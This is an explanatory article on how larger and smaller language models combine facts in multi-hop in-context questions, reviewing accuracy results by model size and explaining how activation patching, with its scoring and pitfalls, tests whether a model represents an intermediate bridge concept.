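# How larger and smaller language models form and combine intermediate concepts in multi-hop in-context questions

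## What is a multi-hop in-context question?

A multi-hop in-context question is a question in a language model's prompt that takes two or more linked facts to answer, where the question itself never names the thing that links them. Here is one:

> Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,

The two examples in the prompt pair a city with its country's capital: Sydney, in Australia, with Canberra, and Nantes, in France, with Paris. Oshawa is in Canada, so the right continuation is Ottawa. The prompt doesn't mention any country or specify that the answer should be a capital. The model has to infer the pattern from the two examples and apply it to a new city, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Researchers call this in-context learning.

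The puzzle comes from *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), which Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) published in revised form at the International Conference on Learning Representations. They work mostly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a family of Google language models, and compare it with the 2-billion-parameter version.

In the puzzle, Oshawa is the source, Canada is the bridge and Ottawa is the target. Each step, from city to country or from country to capital, is a hop. Each worked example is a shot, so the prompt above has two shots, while the study's main experiments use twenty. The answer can be written as a composition of functions, capital(country(Oshawa)). If the examples change to "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33.", the source and bridge stay the same, but the target becomes 1, Canada's telephone code.

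### Two ways to reach Ottawa

A model can get from Oshawa to Ottawa in two ways. It can identify the country Oshawa is in, Canada, and then that country's capital. Or it can use an association between the two city names without identifying the country. Both cities are in Ontario, and plenty of text about the province mentions both, so a model trained on that text may have learned that one name tends to appear near the other. It would then need only a rough signal that the name of an important city should come next.

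*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) points out that a model might also store the combined relation, city to capital, as a single mapping. This would be more systematic than a chance association between two names, but it would still involve no separate step in which the model represents the country.

All of these produce the same word, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one happened. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" simply because her name and that country so often appear together. The researchers judged 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset to be open to such shortcuts. For their own test, they kept only questions whose source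 and answer never appeared together in any of roughly 4.8 billion documents. Oshawa and Ottawa would surely fail that filter, which is a good reason to examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

Inspecting a model's internals may not settle the question either. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) expect several pathways to contribute to a single prediction, from shallow word co-occurrence to real two-step recall. Evidence that the bridge contributes to an answer therefore doesn't show that the model relied on it alone. Models seem to answer both with and without the bridge. Hong and colleagues find signs that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma identifies the country as an intermediate step, while Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, find that models solve some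 tasks with a detectable bridge and others without a detectable one.

### What the prompt states and what it leaves to memory

Experimenters use three kinds of question, which differ in how much of the needed information the prompt contains. "Memory" here means facts stored in the model's weights during training.

| Kind | Example | The relations | The linking facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples-only puzzle | Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa, | Implied by the examples | In memory |
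| Stated-relation question | The mother of the singer of "Superstition" is | Named in the prompt | In memory |
| Stated-facts question | Ann is Bea's mother. Bea is Cal's mother. Cal's grandmother is | Named in the prompt | In the prompt |

The middle example, in which the bridge is Stevie Wonder, is from Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues. The last example follows the pattern in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which uses fathers and grandfathers.

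When a puzzle gives only examples, the model has to infer the relations before it can apply them. Two examples are not enough to identify the relations, because "another well-known city in the same country" fits Canberra and Paris about as well as "the capital" does. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model inferred the wrong relations, even if it could have linked the two facts.

Naming the relations removes this ambiguity, but it also points the model toward the bridge, since "the singer of 'Superstition'" already describes Stevie Wonder. Khandelwal and Pavlick usually leave the relations out for this reason. When they added a short instruction to each prompt, models still failed many combined questions whose single hops they could answer, but this failure rate fell more steeply with model size than it did without the instruction. How much size appears to help therefore depends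 partly on the wording of the prompt.

In a stated-facts question, the model has to find the right sentences in the prompt and chain them, but it doesn't have to recall any facts. The prompt also includes the bridge's name, so a trace of "Bea" inside the network is less surprising than a trace of "Canada" would be in the Oshawa puzzle.

Models can be far more accurate when the facts are in the prompt than when they must recall them. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested three large models (from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families) on chains of real facts, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They first put the facts in the prompt under invented names, so that memory could not help, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains. All three models got every two-hop chain right. Accuracy fell to between 37% and 64% when the models had to recall the facts, even though the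 test used only chains for which the model could answer correctly about each fact separately.

Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models further on invented facts, such as who a fictional character had married and where the spouse was born. When the two facts came from separate training documents, the models could recall each one but combined them no better than chance. They succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or prompt, and often when one of the facts was a real one learned in the original training. Failure on newly taught facts is therefore poor evidence about whether models can combine facts about cities and countries, which they have seen in many contexts.

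Some models also struggle with stated-facts questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences. Three give birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asks for a year. Random guessing scores 33.3%, and no model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text, reliably did better. This result is hard to compare with the one in *ImplicitHop* because the models differ in much besides size and the tasks are worded differently.

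### The parts of a transformer

All these models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Heartbreak Hotel", a song title in Khandelwal and Pavlick's data, becomes "Heart", "break" and "Hotel". Each token occupies one position in the text.

The network keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at every position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Two kinds of component produce these additions.

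- Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the comma after "Oshawa" can look back at the tokens of the city's name and copy over some of what the network has computed there. In these models heads look only backward, never ahead.
- MLP blocks (short for multilayer perceptron) transform the vector at one position at a time, with no view of the others. Balesni and colleagues cite earlier work that located stored facts mostly in the MLP blocks of a few neighbouring layers.

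The numbers that a component puts out on a particular prompt are its activation.

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into logits. A logit is a score for one token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more probable as the next one. In the puzzle, the final position is the comma after "Oshawa", and the model answers correctly if "Ottawa" gets the highest score. Because this step uses only the final position, anything the network computes earlier in the text can affect the answer only if it reaches that comma by the last layer. This is why Hong and colleagues concentrate their experiments there. The drawback is that a head that delivers "Canada" to the comma may have computed the country itself, or may have copied it from the position of "Oshawa", where earlier layers had already computed it.

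The fixed order of the layers also constrains two-hop recall, as Balesni and colleagues explain. Suppose the network completes the step from Oshawa to Canada in its twentieth layer, but stores the fact about Canada's capital only in its tenth. By the time "Canada" is available, the network has already passed the layer where it could look up the capital. The model would need a second copy of the fact after the twentieth layer.

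A language model produces each token in one pass through all its layers, called a forward pass. The research here concerns what happens in that pass, before the model has written any reasoning. A model allowed to write out its reasoning can write "Oshawa is in Canada", then read that sentence and start the second hop from the word "Canada". Researchers call reasoning without written steps latent reasoning, and they test for it by requiring an immediate answer. Latent reasoning matters even for models that normally write out their reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* notes that a model that can take two hops per written step could in principle reason twice as deep as a model that takes one, over the same number of steps.

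### Disentangled and entangled representations

To answer the puzzle by way of the bridge, the network needs to represent, at the final position, both that the country is Canada and that the answer should be a capital. The representation is disentangled if someone can read or change one of these without disturbing the other, and entangled otherwise.

Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Florence's country, and another asks for the telephone code of Oshawa's country. A researcher copies the activation that seems to represent "Canada" from the second prompt into the first. If that activation represents only the country, the model should answer "Ottawa", because the first prompt still asks for a capital. If the activation mixes the country with the request for a telephone code, copying it may transfer both, and the model may answer "1" or something nonsensical.

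Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, define the idea in the same way, by what happens after a swap. They want to change the continent that a model assigns to Paris from Europe to Asia while the model still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". Replacing the whole vector for Paris with the one for Tokyo doesn't achieve this, because it changes everything about the city together. In *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes this test, the whole-vector swap fails completely. Huang and colleagues also allow that some attributes may not be fully separable in a given model. A city's country, for example, determines its continent.

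Hong and colleagues use "disentangled" more loosely. They call an attention head's output disentangled when its activations for prompts about Italy resemble each other and differ from those for prompts about Spain, whether the prompts name a city, a university or a landmark. This grouping is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that one concept can be swapped without affecting others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that changing one feature often affects many concepts, even in idealized settings where the features hardly interact.

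### What "larger" can mean

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values learned during training. The names Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-27B give this count in billions. A designer can add parameters in different parts of a model, and where they go matters for a two-hop question.

More layers let a model perform more steps in sequence, which could help when one lookup has to finish before the next begins. A wider model has a longer residual-stream vector, which gives it more room to represent "Canada" and "capital" separately. More attention heads allow more separate copying operations, and perhaps more specialized ones. Hong and colleagues report that twelve heads make up 0.8% of the attention heads in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, which implies a total of about 1,500.

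In practice these quantities tend to rise together, and developers often train larger models on more text too. Khandelwal and Pavlick plotted their results for the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families against both parameters and layers, and saw diminishing improvements on both plots. This is expected because the deeper models are also the bigger ones, so the plots can't separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count. Gemma 2 has the same problem, since going from 2 to 27 billion parameters changes depth, width and the number of heads at once.

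## Do larger models answer more of these questions correctly?

Larger models generally answer more of these questions correctly, but how many more depends on the kind of question, and two models of the same size can differ as much as a small and a large one. Much of the evidence is based on a measure that excludes questions a model fails because it doesn't know the facts.

### The compositionality gap

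Suppose a model attempts 100 questions like the Oshawa one. When asked about each hop separately, it gets both right for 60 of them. It answers the combined question correctly for 30 of those 60. The compositionality gap is the share of the 60 for which it gets the combined question wrong, which here is 50%. The other 40 questions don't count because the model may lack a fact needed to answer them.

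Press and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2022, found that the gap did not shrink as the GPT-3 models grew, because accuracy on single hops rose faster than accuracy on combined questions. So a model can answer more questions correctly while its gap stays the same. If a larger model gets both hops right for 90 of the 100 questions, and the combined answer right for 45 of those, it answers 15 more than the smaller model's 30, but its gap is still 50%. The 30 additional questions for which the larger model gets both hops right probably involve more obscure facts, which may also be harder to combine.

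The gap also depends on what counts as knowing a fact. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked for each fact in several wordings and required consistent, correct answers. This excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed a single check of each hop. Without the stricter test, the measured failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model. All the models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether smaller models are affected more. Smaller models probably recall facts less reliably, in which case part of any improvement with size comes from more reliable recall.

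### Puzzles that give only examples

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared models of different sizes on four tasks with 100 items each. The model had to give the Spanish for an English word's opposite, add 100 to a number and double the result, name the capital of the country where a park is located, or give the birth year of a book's author. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and only an exact match counted as correct.

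The gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion in the Llama 3 family, and from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion in OLMo 2. The Llama 3 gap did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters, but the 405-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned (further trained to follow requests). That training could have made it worse at continuing a bare pattern, so the plateau may not mean that added size stops helping.

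The task mattered at least as much as model size. Across all 18 tasks, the gap of the 3-billion-parameter Llama ranged from 20% to 100%, a wider spread than between the smallest and largest Llama models. There was zero correlation across tasks between how many of the single hops this model knew and how well it did on the combined questions. A different choice of four tasks could easily have given different averages.

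Some of the failures probably come from misreading the pattern. One item pairs *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* with 1971, the year its author, John Boyne, was born. Someone who sees a book next to a year will probably think of the year of publication first, and a model may too.

Khandelwal and Pavlick's version with instructions removes this problem, since a prompt might begin "Add 100, multiply by 2." before giving its examples. As noted earlier, with these instructions the gap fell more steeply with size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came substantially closer to closing it. So the instructions seem to have helped larger models more. Changing only the layout of the prompt made no significant difference, at least for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which is some evidence that not just any change of wording would have had this effect.

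Letting a model write out its reasoning also narrows the gap. The gap was 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, which could use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning. For OpenAI's models, it was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. That 31-point difference is nearly as large as the difference between the smallest and largest Llama models, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from written reasoning, since OpenAI has not published how the two models differ. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of its time, did no better than the 32-billion-parameter OLMo when both had to answer directly.

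### Questions that name the relations

In the broadest comparison of models on stated-relation questions, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) gave 41 models the shortcut-filtered questions described earlier. Among questions whose single facts a model knew, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. The type of bridge made far more difference. The best models answered about 80% correctly when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. The Oshawa puzzle therefore has an unusually easy type of bridge.

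Newer models can answer questions with longer chains. In an informal 2026 test, Rohan Subramani gave 24 prompts to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, and told them to answer immediately. He ran each prompt at least 20 times per model, and OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning in any run. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

Four of the prompts describe the same city in increasingly indirect ways. The model has to identify the city, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number.

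| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By name: Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. He wrote the questions himself, gives no error bars, and warns that the hop counts in his charts may be off by one.

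Astra and Sol differ in generation as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Subramani suspects that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal vectors through the same layers more than once. He says OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence and denies that recurrence explains it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, cautions that the press report behind the looping claim may have misunderstood the method. He adds that a larger model could also need fewer written steps without looping.

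Training can make a large difference even when size stays about the same. Yu and colleagues compared three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether the telephone or flight came first. The models were about equally reliable on the individual facts, but Qwen3-8B got none of its 17 eligible questions wrong, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 3 of 25 wrong, and DeepHermes-3 got 9 of 19 wrong. Qwen3's developers had used reinforcement learning that rewarded answers they could check, while DeepHermes-3 had learned to imitate written reasoning.

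The samples are tiny, and DeepHermes-3 started from a different underlying model. An experiment by Yu and colleagues is more convincing. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that combine several facts. Its failure rate on four-fact questions dropped by 45 to 62 percentage points, depending on the training setup, while its reliability on single facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. The model's size was fixed, so the improvement must have come from the training. However, these questions involve comparing dates, so no lookup depends on the result of another. The same training might help less when the model must find a bridge first.

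The text used in pretraining also matters. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about individuals, such as their birth dates and closest friends. The models failed questions like "When was Y's closest friend born?" even when they answered 97% of single-hop questions correctly. The researchers then tried nine ways of adding text that combined facts about some of the people. This helped the models answer new combined questions about those people, but never about people missing from that text.

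Karmim and colleagues suggest that this exposure is necessary for combining facts in a single forward pass. If so, comparisons between large and small models are hard to interpret, because large models often train on more text, which will contain more combined facts. But "necessary" may be too strong. Balesni and colleagues got models to combine a real fact with an invented one about a fictional person, and no training text could have combined facts about that person. It may be enough for the model to have seen the bridge in text that combines facts. When both facts were invented, both GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed to combine them, so using a more capable model did not solve that problem.

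### Questions that supply the facts

*Physics of Language Models* offers the best-controlled comparison of sizes. Its models have 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on a trillion tokens from the same collection of text, with a learning rate tuned for each model. As with Gemma 2, though, the larger models are both deeper and wider.

On the birth-year question described earlier, *Physics of Language Models* reports that the 1.3- and 3-billion-parameter transformers stayed within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing, while the 8-billion-parameter ones reached about 50%. This is some progress, but a model could score 50% by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two. Most of the advantage disappeared when the test included 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text.

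With the same 500 tokens of distracting text, transformers of every size gave a directly stated birth year correctly at least 99.5% of the time, so their difficulty came from the extra hop. The test was limited to pretrained models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. An 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, which helps explain why such controlled comparisons rarely go further.

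Yu and colleagues found a similar weakness in an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it 165 questions about invented family relations, locations and numbers, with all the facts in the prompt. The model answered every sub-question correctly for only 36 of them, and it got most of those 36 combined questions wrong. The paper gives a failure rate of 88.9%, but its breakdown by question type adds up to 28 failures out of 36, or 78%. Both figures are far above the same model's 12% failure rate when comparing two remembered dates. Having the facts in the prompt evidently doesn't make every question easy, although the two sets of questions differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

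Much larger models can do very well on stated-facts questions, with perfect two-hop scores in *ImplicitHop*. Performance goes from poor to perfect somewhere between the 8-billion-parameter models and these larger ones, at least on simple chains. But the larger models also had more training of other kinds, so we can't plot accuracy against size from these two results.

In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) set out to study the range in between. They gave models documents about fictional people and organizations and asked them to work out a password-like string, for example by combining a relative's name with that relative's birth year from another section. Each model attempted 15 of these problems, first alone and then as a team of three agents, all running the same model but in different roles. Two of the models are mixture-of-experts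 models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Solved alone | Solved as a team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 13 billion | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 16 billion | 2.4 billion | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 47 billion | 12 billion | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

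This design can't isolate the effect of size. The four models come from different families or generations, and the smaller Llama beat the larger one, presumably because it was newer and better trained. With only 15 problems, the difference between five and one could easily be chance, although twelve against three is harder to attribute to chance. The models could also write out their reasoning and make up to 50 guesses per problem, so the scores are weak evidence of what a model can do in one forward pass.

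Steele and Katz suggest that contextual reasoning might improve sharply at around 50 billion parameters. That estimate depends on a single result for a 70-billion-parameter model, which they took from earlier literature and added to their own data. They call the estimate highly speculative, and I would give it almost no weight.

### Why the kind of question changes the apparent effect of size

The compositionality gap largely excludes failures of recall, but a model given only examples can still misread the pattern or fail to combine the facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick's instructions helped larger models more, so misreading the pattern probably accounts for a greater share of failures in larger models than in smaller ones. If so, puzzles without instructions understate how much better larger models are at combining facts.

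On stated-relation questions, size can look more or less important depending on which questions the researchers keep. Larger models know more facts, so they should score higher overall. They have also seen more text in which the source and the answer appear together, which gives them more shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues controlled for both and found only a small benefit from size. Their result concerns models from 2024, and Subramani's test suggests that current models can do much more in one pass, whatever the reason.

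For stated-facts questions, the measured effect of model size depends heavily on which sizes researchers test. Two models will score about the same if both are near chance or both answer everything correctly, even if one is several times larger. Comparing models across the range of sizes where performance improves could show a large difference.

The comparison between the 2- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models uses examples-only puzzles. If the larger model answers more of them correctly, it may be better at working out from the examples that the answer should be a capital, or better at getting from Oshawa to Canada to Ottawa. Accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

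## How does activation patching show that a model uses the bridge concept?

Activation patching replaces one activation inside a model with the activation from another prompt, to see how the answer changes. Suppose a model is about to answer "Washington", and copying in one attention head's output from a prompt about Japan makes it answer "Tokyo". The later layers are then using something that the head supplies, probably something related to the country. This isn't certain, because a patch can produce the expected answer for other reasons.

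### The three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with two landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one component's activation with the one stored from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

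In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong and colleagues apply this to two-hop puzzles. One of their examples pairs the following prompts, with more worked examples where the dots are:

> Okinawa, Tokyo. … Chicago,

> EPFL, 41. … University of Tokyo,

The first is the normal prompt. It asks for a capital, so the right answer is Washington. The second is the alternative prompt, which asks for a telephone code (EPFL is a university in Switzerland, whose code is 41), so the right answer is 81. The experiment has three steps:

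1. Run the model on the normal prompt and record its logits.
2. Run it on the alternative prompt and store what each attention head puts out at the final comma.
3. Run it on the normal prompt again, but replace one head's output at the final comma with the stored output. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the new logits.

The patch changes the residual stream for every later layer at the final comma, but leaves earlier layers and earlier positions unchanged. The researcher repeats the third step for each head and averages the results over many pairs of prompts. Hong and colleagues used at least 100 prompts per experiment. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, they patched heads two at a time because heads in that model share part of their computation and patching them together tended to have a stronger effect.

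### Why not just remove a head?

A simpler test is ablation, which removes a head's contribution, for example by replacing its output with an average or with noise. If the answer gets worse, the head was doing something useful, but that can have nothing to do with the bridge. One head might keep track of the list format, so that the model produces an answer after the comma and not another city. Removing it would ruin the answer to the Chicago puzzle but would not show how the model gets from Chicago to the United States. Hong and colleagues avoid ablation because it typically finds low-level components like this one.

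Swapping activations between prompts largely solves the problem. Both prompts have the same list format, so the imagined head would produce similar outputs on both, and swapping them would change little. Swapping a head's output can have a large effect only if that output differs between the prompts.

Scrambling information can also make the rest of the network behave abnormally. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, should complete with "Mary". Certain heads copy the answer, and on ordinary sentences they gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", making "John" the right answer, the heads behaved the same way with the names reversed. Adding random noise to that word instead disrupted the copying heads as well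 as hiding the information they needed, and they divided their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

The choice between adding noise and swapping in realistic alternatives can also change the conclusions. In the larger GPT-2 XL, a group of MLP layers looked two to five times as important for recalling facts with noise as with swapping. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping whenever possible, and they worry that ablation, like noise, may make the model behave abnormally.

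### What each answer would mean

The two prompts in the Chicago example differ both in the country and in the kind of answer they ask for. A patch could transfer either of these, both or neither:

| | The model gives a capital | The model gives a telephone code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The country is the United States | Washington | 1 |
| The country is Japan | Tokyo | 81 |

Hong and colleagues look for the type-corrected answer, which combines the alternative prompt's bridge (Japan) with the normal prompt's kind of answer (a capital). That answer is Tokyo, which isn't the right answer to either prompt. If the model answers "Tokyo", the patch seems to have moved only the bridge. The alternative prompt asks for a telephone code because, if both prompts asked for capitals, a head that carried the finished answer "Tokyo" would have the same effect as one that carried "Japan".

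If the model answers 81, the patch has transferred the whole answer. The head's output may have contained either the code itself or both Japan and the request for a code. An answer of 1 would suggest that the head carries the request for a code but not the country.

If the model still answers "Washington" with about the same confidence, the head has no visible influence on this answer. It may still carry information about the country, since another head could be supplying the same information. If "Washington", "Tokyo" and "81" all become less likely, the patch has probably just disrupted the computation.

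Actual results tend to be a mixture, so all four answers are worth checking. *From Isolation to Entanglement* reports that changing one feature often affects other concepts too, so a rise in Tokyo's logit doesn't show that everything else stayed the same.

The model could also output "Tokyo" without using a country, and this example makes that unusually easy. The word is part of the university's name, so a head that only copied a place name from the alternative prompt would produce it. It also appears in the normal prompt, as the answer for Okinawa. Ending the alternative prompt with "EPFL" would be better, since the type-corrected answer would then be Bern, which the name doesn't contain. Averaging over many universities reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because universities are often named after cities, including capitals.

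Hong and colleagues consider a different objection. A model working out Japan's telephone code might also treat "Tokyo" as a fairly likely answer because Tokyo is in Japan, so the patch could be carrying the finished answer "Tokyo". They found that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma gives very low confidence to answers that fit the country but not the question. This weakens the objection, but it only concerns the model's final output. A head could still supply "Tokyo" partway through the network, with later layers suppressing it because the prompt requires a code.

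The head might instead carry the source, with later layers finding the country. If a patch transferred "University of Tokyo", those layers might look up its country and then the capital, and the answer would again be Tokyo. This is less likely because the layers would have to process a university in a prompt whose examples are all cities, but it is still possible. To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers need to compare the head's outputs for different sources in the same country.

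### Scoring the shift

To compare hundreds of heads, researchers need a number. Let D be the logit of the normal answer minus the logit of the type-corrected answer, averaged over many pairs of prompts. D_norm is its value in the ordinary run and D_patched its value after the patch. The logit-difference variation is

> variation = (D_norm − D_patched) / D_norm

In an example with invented logits for a single pair of prompts, Washington has a logit of 20 and Tokyo has 12 before the patch, so D_norm is 8. After the patch, Washington has 15 and Tokyo has 17, so D_patched is −2. The variation is (8 − (−2)) / 8 = 1.25. Washington is about 3,000 times as likely as Tokyo before the patch, and Tokyo is about seven times as likely as Washington afterwards.

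A variation of 0 means the patch left the gap unchanged. At 1 the two answers are tied, and above 1 the type-corrected answer is ahead. A negative value means the patch widened the normal answer's lead. There is no maximum. A complete reversal of the gap, such as from 8 to −8, would give a variation of 2.

Zhang and Nanda divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs, so a score of 1 on their scale means that the patch has fully restored the original answer. That is a stronger result than a score of 1 here, which means only a tie. Their scale wouldn't make sense for the Chicago puzzle, because neither unpatched run should produce "Tokyo".

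Taking the difference between two logits cancels out effects common to both. If a head raises the logit of every capital by the same amount, D stays the same and the head scores zero, as it should in a search for the bridge. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities partly for this reason. They also found that probabilities can hide a head that lowers the right answer's logit. If that answer's probability is already only 3%, the head has little room to lower it further.

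### Why the answer's rank matters too

Suppose a different patch leaves Washington with a logit of 9 and Tokyo with 11 (again invented). D_patched is still −2 and the variation is still 1.25. But both logits are now lower than they were, and Ottawa's, at 13, is higher than either. The variation is the same for this disruption as for a real shift to Japan, because it depends only on the gap between the Washington and Tokyo logits.

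The type-corrected answer's rank in the whole vocabulary does distinguish the two patches. Tokyo ranks first after the first patch, but after the second it ranks below Ottawa and perhaps below hundreds of other words. In one of Hong and colleagues' experiments on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the type-corrected answer typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands before the patch. Replacing the output of one pair of heads moved it into the top ten in at least 73% of cases and to first place in more than 40%.

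The first-place result is more convincing than the top-ten result. A patch that erased the United States without putting Japan in its place might lead the model to rank capitals highly, especially those in the worked examples. With twenty examples drawn from a little over forty countries, the type-corrected capital will often be among them, so it could reach the top ten even if the patch transferred no country. Testing whether Tokyo rises further than the other capitals would be one way to check.

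The variation also becomes unreliable when D_norm is small. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used essentially the same ratio in experiments on GPT-2. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the ratio can be large even when a patch has little effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.505 to 0.5025, the ratio is about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer. In one of Makelov and colleagues' results, the ratio was 46.7%, but the predicted answer changed in only 4.2% of cases. A model that barely prefers the right answer has a small D_norm, so a weak model's variation is harder to interpret than a strong one's.

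### When other components compensate

A patch can leave the answer unchanged even when the patched component normally matters. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that later components can take over when an earlier one stops performing its usual function. In the Chicago example, the patched head might supply Japan while a later head, inactive in the ordinary run, restores the United States. The model would still answer "Washington", so the patched head would look unimportant.

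The information may also be spread over several heads. Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a signal about the order of the two names in sentences like the one about John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search, which learns which direction in an activation to swap. In the layer where the signal mainly appeared, swapping it in the combined attention output produced the predicted answer about 48% of the time, but swapping it in any single head never did. Searching heads one by one could miss a bridge stored this way.

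One remedy is to patch several heads together, but the score then measures their combined effect rather than each head's. When Zhang and Nanda patched neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the separate effects. They suggest that the layers may jointly do something that none can do alone, or that patching a whole block stops the old information from getting through.

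These problems make a low score weak evidence that a head is unimportant. They cast less doubt on a high score, because compensation usually pulls the model back toward its original answer, and a patch that brings "Tokyo" to first place has worked despite that pull.

### States that would not occur naturally

After the patch, one head supplies information about Japan while the rest of the network is still processing Chicago. Ordinary prompts may never produce this combination, so the network's response to it may show little about how the network normally works.

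Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce a state outside a model's natural range. In a simple example, a model's natural states are pairs of numbers that never fall outside a circle of radius 1. Two of these states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are on the circle's edge. Combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre, even though each number occurs in a natural state. Replacing one head's output while keeping all the others mixes two natural states in a similar way.

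This is harmless if the later layers ignore the direction in which the patched state is unusual, because the answer is then the same as it would be for a normal state. Grant and colleagues contrast this with a small invented network in which one unit is inactive for every natural input. They shifted a state from one class toward the other by adding the average difference between the two classes. For one input, this activated the unit, which alone changed the network's decision. The network therefore gave the answer the experimenter expected, but through a mechanism it doesn't use on natural inputs.

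Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far patched states are from natural ones and to repeat the test in different contexts, since a patch that looks harmless in one may change the answer in another. Hong and colleagues vary the context, using cities, universities and landmarks as sources and testing both kinds of answer. They also sometimes multiply the patched output by a constant between 1.5 and 4. A constant of around 2 tends to work best, and the results sometimes get worse at 4. Amplifying an activation makes an unnatural state more likely, so the results without amplification, which include the 73% and 40% figures, are more reliable.

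Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that the distance between a patched activation and the usual ones is an inconsistent guide to whether the patch succeeds for the wrong reason. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses this kind of distance to flag patched activations, and labels them harmful if they also have a large effect on the output. To test such measures, Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers knew that any patch that relied on one was succeeding for the wrong reason. The distance measure used in *reward-lens* picked out these patches fairly well in some tests and did worse than chance in others. Two other common measures were at or below chance in most tests.

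Liu and Chen also looked at the original models, without the added pathways. They replaced the entire residual-stream vector at one position. Whenever the answer changed as intended, they checked whether the change depended on later units being active outside their normal range. It did not in any of eleven combinations of model and task.

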